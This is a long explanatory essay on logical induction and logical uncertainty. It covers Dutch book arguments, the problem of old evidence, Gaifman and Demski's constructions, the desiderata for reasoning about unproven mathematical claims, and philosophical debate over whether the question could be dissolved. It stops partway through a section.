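# Logical induction: a foundational question that was answered rather than dissolved

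## What is the difference between answering a question and dissolving it?

Logical induction is a mathematical account of how to assign degrees of belief to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets out a criterion that such beliefs should meet and an algorithm that meets it. All five authors belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches AI safety and the foundations of reasoning.

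Garrabrant and colleagues asked, roughly, what credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) a reasoner should give to a mathematical claim it can't yet prove or refute. Mathematicians already behave as if some credences were better than others. When Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, then unproven, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. But standard probability theory gave them no way to work out how much to raise it.

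An observer can know exactly which program a computer runs and still be unsure of its output, for two different reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that she did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and she can remove it only by looking at the coin. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and she has not done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things she already knows, and she can remove it by calculation alone. Most practical problems mix the two (an engineer may not know the load on a bridge, and may also not have finished the sums), but logical induction deals only with the logical kind.

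To answer a question is to accept it, in its original or a sharpened form, and give a reply that meets a stated test of success. To dissolve it is to explain so fully how it arises that nothing is left to ask, without replying to it as posed. Someone can also dismiss a question by declaring it meaningless or unimportant without explaining why it seemed to need an answer.

The old riddle about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it shows the difference. A physicist who defines "sound" as vibrations in the air, and offers a recording device as the test, can answer yes. An impatient listener can dismiss the dispute as a squabble over words, perhaps rightly. Neither has dissolved the question, because neither has explained why people keep arguing when they agree that the air vibrated and that nobody heard it. The physicist's more precise question may also no longer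 be the one people cared about. Any formal answer to an informal question carries this risk, including logical induction.

### Dissolving, according to Yudkowsky

The idea of dissolving a question, as used here, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. His *Dissolving the Question* (2008) opens with the puzzle of whether a falling tree makes a sound if no one hears it, then uses free will as its main example. He complains that philosophers habitually try to answer whatever they are asked. Some argue that we have free will and others that we don't. More careful philosophers define the term before arguing. Still others conclude that the notion contradicts itself or has no testable consequences, and stop there.

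Yudkowsky thinks that all of them stop too early. If somebody proved that free will is impossible, people would still think they have it, and the proof wouldn't explain that fact about human psychology. On his account, dissolving the question means describing, step by step, the mental process that produces this belief, in terms that are not themselves confusing.

He describes such a process for the falling tree. In his sketch, a network has one central unit for "sound" and outer units for particular observations, such as whether the air vibrates and whether anyone has an auditory experience. The outer units usually have the same value, so the central unit is a useful shortcut, but in the empty forest their values differ. Every outer value is known, so no observation remains to be made, yet the central unit's value is still unsettled. Yudkowsky suggests that this unsettled state feels from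 the inside like an unanswered question. He says the picture is metaphorical and real neurobiology is far more complicated, so it is a hypothesis about the kind of mechanism at work, not a finding about brains.

Requiring a mechanism rules out many apparent explanations, such as the claim that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and so left more children. Yudkowsky calls that example bogus, but it would fail his test even if it were true, because it gives a reason why an illusion might exist and treats the illusion itself as a brute fact. His standard is also stricter than the one in *Dissolving the Question*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry named after the essay. The entry counts the tree riddle as dissolved once somebody separates the two senses of "sound", which ends the dispute but does not explain why anyone had it.

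In a companion essay, Yudkowsky's *Wrong Questions* (2008), the cue that a question needs dissolving is that nobody can even imagine a concrete state of the world that would settle it. He compares two questions that look equally hopeless. The first is "What did Queen Elizabeth I think as she woke on her fortieth birthday?" The information is probably lost for good, but it is easy to picture what a true answer would be like, so nothing is wrong with the question. The second is "Why does anything exist at all?", for which he cannot picture any satisfactory answer. He admits that he does not know how to resolve it, and he predicts that some insight into how minds work will one day make it go away. He is extrapolating from easier puzzles, and a reader may reasonably want more support for the prediction.

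By this test, the parity of a distant digit of pi belongs with Elizabeth's thoughts, since "even" and "odd" are both easy to picture. It is harder to classify the right credence for someone who has not computed the digit. The digit is either even or odd, but it is much less obvious what fact would make 0.5 the correct credence.

One can start dissolving a question without first deciding whether it is confused. Yudkowsky's *Righting a Wrong Question* (2008) recommends replacing "Do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?", because the belief certainly exists and has traceable causes. For example, he traces his belief that he is wearing socks back through his visual cortex, his retina and the light that reached it to actual socks. A traveller who sees a lake in the desert can trace her belief in the same way and may arrive at a mirage. The inquiry may therefore vindicate the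 belief or explain it away.

According to the Alignment Forum entry, a question can have a firm answer as stated and still need dissolving. Even if people do have free will, for example, that does not explain why so many philosophers have concluded that they do not.

### Is the feeling of being finished a good test?

According to Yudkowsky, a finished dissolution leaves no puzzlement behind, and any lingering dissatisfaction is a sign that the work is incomplete. He holds that a person who really has finished will know it, but he also warns that people often feel finished when all they have is a good refutation.

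The history of physics makes this doubtful. In 1884, while lecturing in Baltimore on the wave theory of light, Lord Kelvin explained his misgivings about Maxwell's electromagnetic theory. Today in Science History's *Make a mechanical model* reproduces a stenographer's record of his remarks, which may not be word for word. Kelvin said that he could understand a thing only if he could build a mechanical model of it "all the way through", and that for this reason he could not "get" the electromagnetic theory. Maxwell's theory was a correct account of light at the scale that concerned Kelvin, yet it left one of the best physicists alive dissatisfied. Worse, his sense of understanding was pulling him towards the wrong theory, because he would have been satisfied by a mechanical model of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves but does not exist.

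Yudkowsky could reply that Maxwell answered a question about light and did not try to dissolve a confusion in Kelvin's head, so perhaps Kelvin's discomfort correctly signalled that something about his own demand for mechanism still needed explaining. That seems a fair defence of the narrow claim, but it does little to make the feeling a practical guide, because Kelvin could not tell from the feeling itself whether it came from a gap in the theory or a habit of his own. The philosopher J. D. Trout makes the general case in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), arguing that this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Philosophers of science have not settled the point. De Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, criticises Trout's argument and defends a pragmatic notion of understanding that matters to knowledge.

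The evidence that free will has been dissolved is mixed. Yudkowsky set it as an exercise and later found that he had to write out the solution. The LessWrong Wiki's *Free will* calls the question "fully and completely dissolved". In *Seq Rerun Dissolving the Question*, a later LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader tried the exercise and proposed that people feel free because their rough model of themselves allows several actions where only one will happen. Another reader objected that the same is true of a mechanical random number generator if you don't know how it works, yet nobody thinks the generator has free will. The first reader patched the account, then conceded that it was still incomplete. The thread tests only that reader's attempt, not Yudkowsky's solution. But the generator objection was more informative than any report of satisfaction could have been, because it identified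 something specific that the account failed to explain, and other people could check it.

### Deconfusion

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, calls the broader activity deconfusion. In a 2018 MIRI strategy update, he defines it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He counts logical induction among MIRI's successes at deconfusion, though not as a full answer.

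Soares illustrates this with infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides of that equation, which gives 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700, he says, were no less confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out, not because he had become a better mathematician than those of 1700.

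Cantor's central idea is that two collections have the same size when their members pair off with nothing left over. If we add eight new objects to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8 and each old number n with n + 8. Everything has a partner, so the enlarged collection is the same size as the original, which answers the child's question about 8 plus infinity. But removing all the even numbers from the whole numbers leaves infinitely many, while removing every number above 8 leaves only eight. Both remove an infinite collection from an infinite collection, so "infinity minus infinity" does not pick out any one size. The question about subtracting from both sides therefore has no answer as posed, but we can explain the expectation behind it. With finite collections, the remainder depends only on how many things we remove, and people wrongly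 expect the same of infinite ones.

So the same piece of mathematics answered one question about infinity and, near enough, dissolved its neighbour. Deconfusion can end either way.

Soares stresses that people can also pass a formal account on to each other. His other examples include Maxwell, who expressed in three lines the intuitions that Faraday had spread over hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. This is the theory that Kelvin could not "get". Evidently, a formal account can let people reason without talking nonsense even if it doesn't satisfy everybody, and it is easier to check from outside whether people are talking nonsense than whether they are all satisfied.

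### Some terms from logic and probability

A formal theory consists of a language with an exact grammar, a set of starting sentences called axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers, is the usual example. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. A theorem is a sentence that has a proof. Refuting a sentence means proving its negation.

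A sentence is independent of a theory if the theory can neither prove nor refute it. Kurt Gödel showed that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. It cannot refute that sentence either, because everything it proves about the whole numbers is true. A sentence can be unproven so far without being independent. For example, whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even cannot be independent of Peano arithmetic, because a finite calculation settles it. A reasoner usually does not know whether a famous conjecture has a proof, a refutation, or neither.

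Credences should also obey laws, and those that obey the laws of probability are called coherent. If A implies B, the credence in A should be no higher than the credence in B. In an example from Pettigrew's *The Dutch Book Arguments*, nobody should be more confident that sea levels will rise by over two metres in the next century than that they will rise by over one metre, since the larger rise includes the smaller. The credences in a sentence and in its negation should add up to 1, and every theorem should get credence 1.

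The traditional argument for obeying the rules of probability treats a credence as a price. A reasoner with credence 0.6 in a sentence regards $0.60 as a fair price, to buy or to sell, for a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives the example of someone who pays $0.50 for a ticket on rain today and $0.60 for a ticket on no rain. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she spends $1.10, gets back $1, and loses $0.10 whether or not it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the reasoner but together are certain to lose her money. Even a small error is enough. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone with credences of 0.51 in a sentence and 0.51 in its negation loses two cents. If the two credences add up to less than 1, she loses money by selling the tickets instead.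 With credences of 0.4 and 0.5, she sells both for $0.90 and then has to pay out $1.

The same trick works against anyone who breaks the sea-level rule. Suppose somebody has credence 0.3 in a rise of over two metres and only 0.2 in a rise of over one metre. A bookmaker can guarantee that she loses at least $0.10 by selling her the two-metre ticket for $0.30 and buying the one-metre ticket from her for $0.20. If the sea rises by more than two metres, she collects $1 and owes $1, so she is still down the $0.10 difference in price. If it rises by between one and two metres, she owes $1 and collects nothing, so she loses $1.10. If it rises by less than one metre, neither ticket pays and she loses $0.10.

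An observer who gives credence 0.5 to "the digit of pi is even" and 0.5 to "the digit of pi is odd" seems sensible, and the rain trick does not work on her because her credences add up to 1. But one of those sentences is a theorem, and coherence demands credence 1 in every theorem. Anybody who has run the program can sell her a worthless ticket for $0.50. Under the definition, she is incoherent until she finishes the calculation, because the definition assumes logical omniscience, the condition of already knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. Unlike the bookmaker who exploits inconsistent prices on rain without knowing anything about the weather, the one who exploits her has to compute the digit first.

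## Why was it unclear how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims?

The laws of probability allow uncertainty about dice and weather, but not about a digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues show why with a single implication. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. In formal logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so "if 1+1=2, then the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" is true, even though its two halves have little to do with each other. Anyone who calculated the digit could prove it. But when A implies B, credence in B has to be at least as high as credence in A, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1+1=2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same reasoning makes her certain that it isn't, so she can't have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 in either case.

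In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks for the digit of pi at position 10^100, which nobody has the computing power to find, and expects readers to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 0.1. Yet nothing about the digit is random, and mathematicians have not even proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi. People also have subtler credences about mathematics. Before anyone has tried to divide a large number N by anything, a reasonable credence that N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number. In a comment on Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan, who said that experts had no common view of the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes, until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture. According to Morgan,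 evidence for the broader conjecture then convinced them of the Poincaré conjecture, although that evidence had no direct bearing on it.

Assigning a probability such as 0.5 or 0.1 and then reasoning as usual doesn't work either. *Logical Uncertainty*, an Alignment Forum page, describes a bet on whether the digit at position 10^100 is odd. The bettor gives odd and even a probability of 0.5 each, but one of the two is false, and in classical logic a false mathematical statement implies anything, including "I will win $1 billion". If she calculates the bet's value by asking what follows from each possibility, her answer is at least $500 million, whatever the actual stakes.

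The classical Dutch book argument, which is meant to separate good credences from bad ones, makes the problem worse because every human mathematician fails its test. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells (1990) with pointing out that, to guarantee a profit, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Someone with credence 0.1 that an uncomputed digit is a 7 therefore fails, and so does someone who picked 0.99 for no reason.

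### Relaxing the rules

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. According to *Logical Induction*, he proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners of limited ability and wanted their credences to be computable. Ian Hacking (1967) suggested another way to weaken coherence, in which a reasoner may have more credence in A than in B, even though A implies B, until she proves the implication. Hacking also discussed ways of weakening the Dutch book test to match.

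This permits a credence of 0.1 in the digit until the reasoner finishes the calculation, but it also permits 0.99. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rule until a proof is found leaves open the original question of what the credence should be before then. Eells found other flaws in Hacking's solution, though he too wanted a weaker Dutch book test.

Leonard Savage, also writing in 1967, asked for something more definite. Without better information about a claim, a reasoner's credence should match the rate at which similar claims are true, which gives 0.1 for each possible value of a distant digit. This rule is plausible but hard to state exactly, because any claim resembles many others. A hundred-digit number has about 1 chance in 230 of being prime if we compare it with all numbers of its size. If it is odd and we compare it only with other odd numbers of that size, the chance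 is about 1 in 115. The second figure is better, but we know that only because we know that even numbers above 2 are never prime. A general method would need to find the useful comparisons itself.

Savage also wanted probability theory to account for the time and effort that thinking takes. A reasoner with a deadline can't wait for every calculation to finish and needs some way to judge which ones are worth starting. Good, Hacking and Savage all saw what was wrong with the existing theory, and Savage listed formal requirements for a better one, but none of them had a procedure for producing acceptable credences.

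### The problem of old evidence

Scientists run into the same gap when a new theory explains something they already knew. Astronomers had long known that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the sun slowly shifts in a way that Newtonian mechanics could not explain. General relativity explained it, and physicists counted this as strong evidence for the theory. Clark Glymour (1980) argued that Bayesian probability can't make sense of that reaction, and Daniel Garber (1983) called the difficulty the problem of old evidence.

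The difficulty appears as soon as one puts the numbers into Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence. For a theory T and evidence e, the rule is

P(T given e) = P(e given T) × P(T) / P(e).

If the scientists were already certain of e, then P(e) and P(e given T) both equal 1, and the right-hand side is just P(T). So evidence that everybody already accepts can't raise anyone's credence in a new theory.

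One natural reply is that the physicists did learn something new, the logical fact that Einstein's theory implies the observed orbit. Corfield, in his comment on Yuan's essay, works through a similar case in mathematics. A student has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top sliced off. After checking that it gives the right answer for a cylinder, she has credence 0.5 that it is correct. A friend tells her that, if she sets the height to zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but not that her formula agreed with it. If the formula is correct, it was bound to agree. If she had given credence 0.1 to the formula being wrong but passing this check anyway, her new credence should be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

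Corfield's calculation matches how a sensible student would react, but a coherent reasoner couldn't make it. Whether the formula is correct and whether it agrees with the area of a ring are both mathematical questions, so a coherent reasoner would have had credence 0 or 1 in each claim before the friend said anything. Corfield is applying Bayes' theorem to credences that break the laws from which the theorem follows, and he has to choose the 0.5 and the 0.1 himself. Garber and Richard Jeffrey both suspected that solving the problem of logical omniscience would help with the problem of old evidence. Eells later found flaws in Garber's arguments, and the omniscience problem was still unsolved.

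### Credences for every sentence at once

In 1964, Haim Gaifman gave coherence an exact form for logic by studying assignments of a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence of a formal language. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) states the definition with two main conditions. The first is that every theorem gets 1. The second is that if a theory proves that two sentences are not both true, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of the credences in each. The other rules of coherence follow from these.

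Gaifman proved that every coherent probability assignment is a weighted mixture of complete theories. A complete theory starts from the original axioms and settles every remaining sentence as true or false without contradicting itself. For example, Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute the sentence expressing its own consistency. Some complete theories contain this sentence and others contain its negation, so a reasoner might give the first group a total weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If she later accepts that Peano arithmetic is consistent, she drops the theories containing the negation and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1.

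Gaifman's account therefore works well for independent sentences, but it doesn't help with the digits of pi, because every complete theory in the mixture contains all the theorems, including the true value of each digit. According to *Inductive Coherence*, a coherent assignment describes where a reasoner might end up if she could think forever.

No program can compute such an assignment, either. If one could, checking whether each sentence's probability was closer to 1 or to 0 would separate every provable sentence from every refutable one, and logicians have shown that no program can do that for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic. The essay *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* adds that any computable distribution assigns probability zero to the set of all logically consistent possibilities.

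Abram Demski (2012) therefore aimed for a program whose credences converge to a coherent assignment. *An Untrollable Mathematician* outlines the random process that defines this assignment. The process starts with the axioms and draws sentences at random forever, giving every sentence some chance of being picked. It keeps a sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far and discards it otherwise. The credence in a sentence is the probability that it is ever kept. A theorem is bound to be kept eventually, because nothing the process keeps can contradict it. An independent sentence is kept in some runs, while in others its negation is kept first, so its credence lies between 0 and 1.

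No program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent, but a program can search for contradictions among short proofs, then longer ones, and correct its credences as it goes. Demski used this method to get a procedure that a computer could run and whose credences converge to coherent values.

He had no guarantee about the credences before the limit. For example, if a program returns either 0 or 1 and a reasoner has not yet run it on the number 7, a procedure that is coherent in the limit can still give credence 1 to both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" until the program finishes. *Inductive Coherence* points out that Demski's requirement to believe every theorem with a short enough proof does not solve this problem. A claim about a long calculation has no short proof, so the requirement does not constrain the credence in that claim until the calculation is nearly over.

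Participants in the LessWrong discussion *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff* argued about how much this matters for methods that generate random theories. One said that such a method might rule out 0 as the last digit of the trillionth prime and still be unable to use that fact to move its credence in 3 away from 0.5. (A prime that large can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and four credences of 0.5 add up to 2.) Another replied that a limited consistency check would still enforce whatever laws of arithmetic it had found. That may well be right, but the result then depends entirely on the quality of the check, which Demski's limit does not constrain.

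### Learning from examples

Mathematicians are also swayed by examples. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and each even number that passes the test seems to make the conjecture a little more credible. Gaifman proposed, in effect, that a reasoner's credence in a true universal claim should approach 1 as she checks more instances, provided she eventually reaches every one. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property Gaifman inductivity.

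A way of assigning probabilities that seems reasonable can stop a reasoner from ever learning a general claim from examples. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with an old puzzle about black ravens. Suppose there are infinitely many ravens, and the reasoner treats the colour of each as a separate fair coin toss. After she sees a thousand black ravens, her credence that the next is black is still 0.5, and her credence that the next hundred are all black is 0.5^100. Her credence that all ravens are black is therefore 0, and she remains certain that a non-black raven exists no matter how many black ones she sees.

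She can avoid this by giving the universal claim some credence at the start. Say she puts 0.1 on "all ravens are black" and spreads the other 0.9 over the coin-toss picture. Her credence that the first ten ravens are all black is then 0.1 + 0.9/1024, or about 0.1009. By Bayes' theorem, once she has seen ten black ravens, her credence in the universal claim is 0.1/0.1009, or about 0.99, and it keeps rising towards 1 as she sees more black ravens. Hutter and colleagues prove that, in general, the universal claim must start with a credence above 0, and that this credence must equal the limit of the credences in longer and longer runs of instances.

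Gaifman's requirement that a reasoner learn from examples conflicts with another attractive requirement, non-dogmatism, under which a reasoner should never settle on credence 0 or 1 without a proof or refutation. One example is the sentence expressing the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which amounts to "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction". Peano arithmetic can verify this for each particular number, so a reasoner who learns from examples will become certain of it. But Peano arithmetic can't prove the sentence itself, so a non-dogmatic reasoner who accepts only proofs in that theory must always keep some doubt.

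Hutter and colleagues give up the strict version. Roughly, they require nonzero credence only for sentences that can be true in a world where every object has a name in the language. A counterexample to consistency would have to be an extra "number" beyond all the ordinary ones, with no numeral to name it, so they can rule it out. They show that credences with both properties exist, but their construction depends on questions that no program can decide. They call a reasoning agent built on it fictitious and leave open how to approximate it.

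Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in July 2013 that no approximation would be good enough. They wrote up the theorem after a MIRI workshop, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced its release. A Π1 statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, says that something holds for every x, where a finite calculation settles each instance. A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that...", as in the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every number there is a pair of twin primes above it. Sawin and Demski proved that if a computable procedure's credences in true Π1 statements all converge to 1, and the credences meet some mild coherence conditions, then some short, true Π2 statements end up with credences as close to 0 as you like. *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff* gives a version in which some true Π2 statements get a credence of exactly 0.

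The twin prime conjecture illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a program revises its credences forever, each credence converges, and the credence in every true Π1 statement converges to 1. If the conjecture is false, then there are no twin primes above some number N. That is a true Π1 statement, so its credence converges to 1. Since it contradicts the conjecture, the credence in the conjecture converges to 0. The same is true of every false Π2 statement.

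Now suppose that the credence in every true Π2 statement settled above some floor, say 0.1. Anyone could then sort the true statements from the false ones by watching whether their credences ended up above or below 0.05. But by a standard result in the theory of computation, no program can do this sorting, even if it can revise its answer for each statement any finite number of times. So for any floor above zero, some true Π2 statements must end up with credences below it.

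A reasoner in this position would be almost certain that some true statements were false, and further thought would not change that. This drawback made Gaifman inductivity unsuitable for anyone who wanted a procedure that a computer could run.

### Seventeen requirements

Garrabrant and colleagues say a major obstacle in the field was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution. Meanwhile, researchers listed properties that a good reasoner ought to have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of these "desiderata" in 2016.

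Some of the requirements repair the old theory. The method should be computable. Its credences should be coherent in the limit and approximately coherent before then, so that a reasoner who realises that two claims exclude each other stops giving both high credence, even if she can't yet settle either. Her conditional probabilities should roughly obey Bayes' theorem. Nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against her in practice, which is the weaker test that Hacking and Eells had called for.

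Other requirements concern learning. The reasoner's credences should follow the observed frequencies when she has no better information, as Savage wanted, and they should be calibrated, so that about 30 per cent of the claims to which she gives credence 0.3 turn out to be true. Given enough time, she should predict sequences as well as the ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, which does about as well as any computable predictor but is not itself computable. She should also satisfy Gaifman inductivity and be able to give a new theory credit for explaining old evidence.

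Two more requirements keep the reasoner from becoming certain too early. The first is non-dogmatism, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace to Rudolf Carnap. She should not give a credence of 0 or 1 to a claim that has been neither proved nor disproved, because Bayes' theorem can never move a credence away from those values. The second extends this to whole theories. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and a reasoner could give every finite set of them a positive credence while giving the entire set a credence of zero. As far as Garrabrant and colleagues know, Demski was the first to state formally that this should not happen to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list.

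The list also covers her beliefs about herself. If she knows something, she should know that she knows it, although Garrabrant and colleagues are unsure this is always desirable, since it is unclear where the regress should stop. She should also have self-trust, expecting her future credences to be at least as accurate as her present ones. Kurt Gödel and others showed that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for a formal proof system, but mathematicians mostly manage to trust their future reasoning.

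The last three concern using the credences. The method should run efficiently, concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision, and give sensible answers to questions about impossible situations. For example, a logician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, everything would follow, because a contradiction implies every sentence. A number theorist would give the much more useful answer that some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. Such questions matter for decisions because a deterministic program choosing between two actions has to consider what would happen if it produced an output that it will not produce.

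No method could have satisfied all seventeen requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues note that computability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity are already incompatible as a set. Anyone who wanted to answer the question would have to decide which requirements to give up.

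## Could the question have been dissolved instead?

One could deny that any credence between 0 and 1 is correct, instead of choosing which requirements to give up. Some philosophers hold that an ideally rational person would already be certain of every theorem, so an intermediate credence is a defect. Others hold that people who seem unsure about mathematics are really unsure what the words mean. A blunter critic could say that mathematicians who call a conjecture "probably" true aren't talking about probability.

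A bookmaker offers a bettor a ticket that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. The bettor has one minute to decide and no computer, and they will look up the digit afterwards. Buying the ticket for 5 cents seems sensible, but buying it for 20 cents does not. A credence of 0.1 fits both judgements, while someone with a credence of 0.99 would pay 98 cents. Anyone who wants to dissolve the question should be able to say what the bettor ought to do, and why 0.1 seems so much more reasonable than 0.99.

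### Is a middling credence just a defect?

In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies (2015) argues that ideal rationality requires certainty about every logical truth. He thinks this is true of how people ought to reason, not just a convenient simplification.

The philosopher Richard Foley had objected that, if knowing all of logic is an ideal, then so is knowing every fact about the world, and nobody thinks that rationality requires that. Smithies replies that ignorance of logic spoils a person's reasoning in a way that ignorance of the world does not. He takes an example from David Christensen. Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she doesn't put the two together. Cherry also knows that anyone near a cub is in danger, but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly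 has reasoned badly. Christensen argued that a person who never made mistakes like Kelly's would be logically omniscient, though she still wouldn't know every fact about the world.

Smithies adds a thought experiment about a demon that deceives someone. If the demon feeds her false sensory experiences, she can be perfectly rational and still be wrong about nearly everything around her. But if it makes contradictions seem true to her, and she believes them, it has damaged her rationality.

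Smithies limits his argument to logic, but he thinks his reasons extend to other subjects that people can know about without observation, which would include the digits of pi. On his account, a logical truth itself justifies belief in it, and working through a proof only enables someone to use a justification she already had. If the same goes for arithmetic, the bettor already has a justification for being certain about the digit. She should pay up to $1 for the ticket if the digit is a 7, and nothing otherwise. This advice is correct, but she can't act on it within the minute.

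It also doesn't explain why 0.1 seems better than 0.99. The ideal credence is 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't, so which of the two is closer to the ideal depends on the digit. A credence of 0.1 is closer for nine of the ten possible digits, but that favours it only if the ten digits deserve roughly equal weight, which is the judgement that needed explaining.

The best reply is that an ideal need not guide people who can't live up to it. Smithies grants that no human can be certain of every logical truth, but he denies that this exempts anyone from the ideal. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, and their belief is irrational even though they can't help it. He also distinguishes ideal standards from ordinary ones, which allow for human limitations, including some ignorance of logic. That seems a fair defence of the ideal, but the bettor is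 left with the ordinary standards, and she still needs to know whether those favour 0.1 or 0.99.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, argues that even an ideally rational person need not be logically omniscient. He distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". In the first, a theorist ignores limits on memory and speed, much as physicists sometimes ignore friction, but this only makes the theorist's work easier. In the second, which Smithies has in mind, an ideal person never breaks a rule of rationality. Dogramaci sees no reason why such a person would have unlimited speed or memory, since no rule of rationality tells people to calculate faster, just as nobody has a duty to count the jellybeans in every jar.

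Dogramaci explains Kelly's mistake with an idea from Gilbert Harman, who thought that people should avoid cluttering their minds with consequences that don't matter to them. Kelly should have drawn the conclusion because she ought to care whether she is in danger and it was only one easy step away. This doesn't imply that she should also have worked out Fermat's last theorem. Christensen had compared the ideal reasoner to an ideal chess player, since we understand what it means to say that even Garry Kasparov falls short of ideal play. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to move on every turn, whereas a thinker can often leave a question alone.

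The bettor is more like the chess player. She cares about the digit, and she has to buy the ticket or turn it down before the minute is up. Dogramaci proposes rules that apply to her: once she has a proof, she should become certain, and until then her credences in the ten possible digits should add up to 1, because she knows that exactly one is right. But the second rule allows her a credence of 0.991 in 7 and 0.001 in each of the others. Dogramaci would like to state the conditions a person must meet before adopting a particular credence, but he finds them hard to formulate. So whether or not omniscience is the ideal, someone still has to say which credence the bettor should have before she does the calculation.

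### Is the bettor unsure about words?

Suppose that to believe something is to rule out some of the ways the world might have been. A mathematical truth holds however the world might have been, so believing it rules nothing out, and there seems to be nothing for anybody to be ignorant of. Robert Stalnaker proposed that people who seem ignorant of such a truth are really ignorant of what a sentence means.

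Some cases do work like this. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, imagines walking around in a T-shirt and saying that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. Similarly, someone who has never learned the word "dodecahedron" may say that she doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has 12 faces.

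On this account, the bettor is unsure whether the sentence on her ticket expresses a truth. Whether it does depends partly on how people use words, and they might have used them differently. She can therefore have a credence of 0.1 that the sentence is true without breaking any law of probability, which is an advantage of the account.

The difficulty is that she understands the sentence. She knows what a digit is, what pi is and how to count to 87,653, so a dictionary wouldn't help her. Schwarz thinks many cases are like this. He once explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is divisible by 3, the number is divisible by 3 exactly when a + b is. He didn't tell her anything new at any step, not even about the meanings of words. His blunders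 at chess are similar. He may overlook a checkmate two moves away, although he already knew about every move it involves.

Schwarz concludes that the problem is access to information, since people often have all the information they need but haven't put it into a form they can use. Some philosophers, starting with David Lewis, describe this by dividing a person's information into fragments that she fails to combine. Schwarz finds the idea promising but too crude, because people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight. He wants a model of how people store and retrieve information, but isn't sure that a simple, general one exists.

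Such a model would come closer than anything else here to Yudkowsky's standard for dissolving a question, because it would describe how the uncertainty arises. It might explain in detail why the bettor can't produce the digit within a minute. But she already knew she couldn't, and she would be just as unable to produce it if her credence were 0.99.

A supporter of Stalnaker could reply that he never set out to price tickets. He replaced a puzzling question, what the right credence in a necessary truth is, with a familiar one about a fact that could have been otherwise. Probability theory can handle such facts, but it only constrains how the bettor's credences fit together, and she can make 0.991 fit as easily as 0.1. She still has to decide how confident to be that a sentence is true before she has worked it out. Garrabrant and colleagues also assign probabilities to sentences, so they could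 accept Stalnaker's account and keep working on the same problem.

### Is "probably" just loose talk?

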